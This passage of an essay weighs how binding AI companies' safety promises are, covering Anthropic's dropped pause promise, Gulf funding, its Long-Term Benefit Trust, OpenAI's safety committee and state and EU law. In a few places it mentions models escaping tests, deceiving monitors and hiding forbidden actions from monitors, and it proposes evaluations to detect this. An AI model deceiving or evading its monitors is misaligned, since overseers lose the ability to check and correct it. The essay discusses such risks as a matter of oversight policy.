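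Margalit's idea applies to money from the Gulf, but not to a company that weakens its own safety promise, because that involves no deal with a regime. Critics could point to the way the UAE and Qatar have treated many of their migrant workers, but they would also have to show that Anthropic's deal helps to maintain that treatment. Profits from a minority stake make little difference to states that are already very rich. The charge would be stronger against a company that sold them a system for watching dissidents, or one that bought from slave plantations, as Cadbury did. The investment probably isn't rotten in Margalit's sense, so it should be judged by the seven tests.

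### Two of Anthropic's decisions

The table applies the tests to Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause unilaterally and its 2025 decision to take money from Gulf states.

| Test | Dropping the promise to pause | Taking Gulf money |
|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong | Failed | Passed, but only to staff |
| No cleaner course | Failed | Depends on whether Anthropic could have raised enough elsewhere |
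| Enough expected good | Depends on whether Anthropic's staying at the frontier lowers the total risk | Depends on whether Anthropic's staying at the frontier lowers the total risk |
| Authority | Failed | Depends on whether the stakes fall under US review of foreign investment |
| Public | Passed | Failed |
| Condition and date for going back | Failed: a partial condition, no date | Failed: neither |
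| Outside price | Failed | Failed |

Anthropic explained why it dropped the promise but did not say that it had let anybody down. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral promises no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. He presented the change as a renewed commitment to safety. That may be a good defence of the new policy, but it does not address the effect on people who relied on the old one.

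Anthropic could also have compromised less by keeping the promise until the situation it feared arose, which by its own account had not happened. Its defenders can reply that giving notice early is more honest than dropping a promise as soon as keeping it becomes difficult. But Anthropic could have announced a narrow exception early and kept the rest of the promise.

The Gulf money is harder to judge. Amodei admitted the wrong to his staff, but his case for taking the money depends on how much Anthropic could have raised elsewhere. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) estimated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. So it could perhaps have managed without Gulf investors. But it had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and nobody knew in July 2025 how easily it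 would raise money a year later.

The US government can block foreign investments on national security grounds, but it mainly reviews those that give the investor control, a board seat or access to sensitive technology. Amodei wanted purely financial investors. That limit makes the money safer, but it also makes officials less likely to review the deal.

Adding up the passes and failures would be a mistake. Nielsen would look only at the expected good and the cleaner alternatives, and he would have to settle the disputed facts before condemning anyone. But some of the failures would be easy to repair. Anthropic could still acknowledge that it let people down and name a date by which it will either restore the promise or publish its reasons for not doing so.

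### Who could hold a company to a date

A date is of little use if the company can ignore it. By late 2026, several arrangements existed that might let somebody enforce one.

| Arrangement | Who can use it | Who can change it | Has it stopped anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, mainly through directors they appoint | Founders and employees together | No public case |
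| OpenAI Foundation | Its board, or its safety committee for a release | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | No public case |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | They can investigate but have no known power to halt anything | Anthropic | No public case |
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | The legislature, or Congress by overriding it | No public case |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state's attorney general | The legislature, or Congress by overriding it | Takes effect in January 2027 |
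| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The European Parliament and member governments | No public case |

Some of these are very new, and a threat can work even if no one carries it out. Still, none of them caused the suspension of Mythos 5 in June, which was the nearest thing to a forced stop.

### Anthropic's trustees

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company created the Trust because the law on public benefit corporations lets directors weigh the public's interests but does not make them answer to the public. The Trust has five seats, for people with no financial stake in the company. It holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees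 in October: the health executive Neil Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

The trustees probably can't halt a model themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a translated *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. Both accounts could be right if the Trust has a veto over a few large matters, such as a sale of the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the blogger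 loops, found that Anthropic had to notify the Trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The law professor Kevin Frazier, though, could find nothing in the filing that required management to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

The Trust has also been slow to use the power it certainly has. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. One of them resigned in May, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break ties. When asked whether the Trust really elects a majority, the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston gave a qualified yes ("Kinda").

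Critics worried for years that investors could get rid of the Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* said that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end it. The share sale in November reduced the danger from outside investors, because the seven founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single share. They keep that majority until the number of founders in the arrangement has been below three for 90 days. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees, whom the trustees are supposed to restrain, can together overrule the Trust.

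No outsider yet knows how the trustees would behave if safety became very expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Until then, Frazier's description of the Trust as "a gamble of sorts" on the trustees' character seems fair.

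### The OpenAI Foundation's committee

The OpenAI Foundation has a clearer power to stop a model, because its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release under OpenAI's memorandum with California's attorney general. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano attends the company's board meetings but can't vote.

However, unless the committee chooses to step in, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, Stokel-Walker reports. This arrangement made Saunders uncomfortable in 2023. The committee improves on it, but most of the Foundation's directors also help run the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

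The Foundation can also remove every director of the company, but nobody has yet tested the nonprofit's power in a dispute over a dangerous model. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had prompted Altman's dismissal in 2023.

The memorandum is a stronger promise than the Charter or the company's safety framework because OpenAI can't easily rewrite it on its own. But OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to change it, and one person interviewed by Fortune would not be surprised if it did so after finding that its structure made its shares hard to sell.

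### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic is the only company here that has let outside evaluators work inside it with access much like an employee's. They had started work by the end of November, according to Amodei. A White House agreement on superintelligence has since encouraged similar steps across the industry.

The evaluators' access could fix a problem, since an evaluator with no shares in the company has less reason than its managers to overlook a dangerous model. But Anthropic invited the evaluators and can presumably ask them to leave. They would be much more useful with a contract that let them publish a warning without the company's permission.

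Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's filing that evaluators were the only part of Amodei's plan it would carry out by itself. Anthropic has since also taken some steps alone. Its six-week delay applies to pretraining, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait is short and the rule is experimental, but the wait starts with a definite event and lasts a fixed time, so an evaluator could check whether Anthropic had kept the rule.

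### What the law requires

The RAISE Act and California's SB 53 put their main duties on frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Lawfare reports that some startups think this threshold will not spare them the burden. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who warn about catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act has similar requirements, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of SB 53's usual 15 days.

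SB 53 makes a company's promise a legal duty, but only while the promise stays in the company's framework. A developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. In 2026, Anthropic could therefore drop a promise to pause without breaking the law.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and Anthropic took in about that much every eight minutes in the third quarter, based on Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion for the quarter.

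The EU AI Act gives officials much more power. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce what the law calls systemic risks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require safeguards and, if necessary, restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at that quarter's level for a year, 3% would be about $2 billion. But the developer of a withdrawn model could still sell it outside Europe and use it to build the next one.

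None of these laws would make Anthropic restore its promise to pause. If the company did restore it, it could combine existing arrangements to make the promise harder to drop. It could put the promise in the framework that California enforces, and add a rule to its certificate of incorporation that only the trustees may approve removing it. Founders and employees might still be able to overrule the trustees, but they would have to do so openly and by a vote.

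### "We would stop"

Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people can build AI safely. That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, and it follows from his own argument. A careful company is worth having in the race only if care makes a difference, and if nobody could build AI safely, Anthropic would have nothing to offer by staying.

It is hard to say what observation would trigger the promise. If a model deceives the people monitoring it, one training method has failed, but the next might work. No experiment can show that every possible method will fail. Even Carlsmith and Coxon could agree that people might build AI safely if they took long enough, so Amodei could come to agree with them without triggering the promise.

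Amodei has kept his belief even after the models' escapes from tests and Hubinger's admission about superintelligence. He responded with a delay and a proposal for laws. That was reasonable, but it means neither was the kind of event that would make him stop.

He also didn't define stopping. Anthropic could stop training new models, stop selling them or stop using them for its own research. Saunders thought it unrealistic for an AI company to close, and suggested that it work on making its models more reliable instead of more capable.

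The "we" who would judge are presumably Anthropic's leaders, who have strong reasons not to change their minds. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei has to believe good practices can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. By Mowshowitz's reading, the company has also told investors that it will lose to rivals unless its models learn to improve themselves. If the trustees stopped believing AI could be made safe before Amodei did, they could replace most of the directors, who could then replace him. The founders and employees could prevent this by overruling the trustees first.

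Some outsiders doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down. When it suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, it said all the leading companies would have to take part and prove they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". Amodei's later six-week delay is some evidence against his view, but it isn't conclusive.

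Anthropic could replace the promise with one that other people could judge. For example, it could give outside evaluators 60 days to test whether its newest model can hide forbidden actions from its monitors. If the model succeeded in more than an agreed share of the tests, Anthropic would not train a more capable one until the evaluators confirmed that the problem was fixed, and only the trustees could grant an exception. This rule would miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. It would also sometimes stop Anthropic when there was no real danger, so it would have to decide beforehand how much of its lead it was willing to lose that way.
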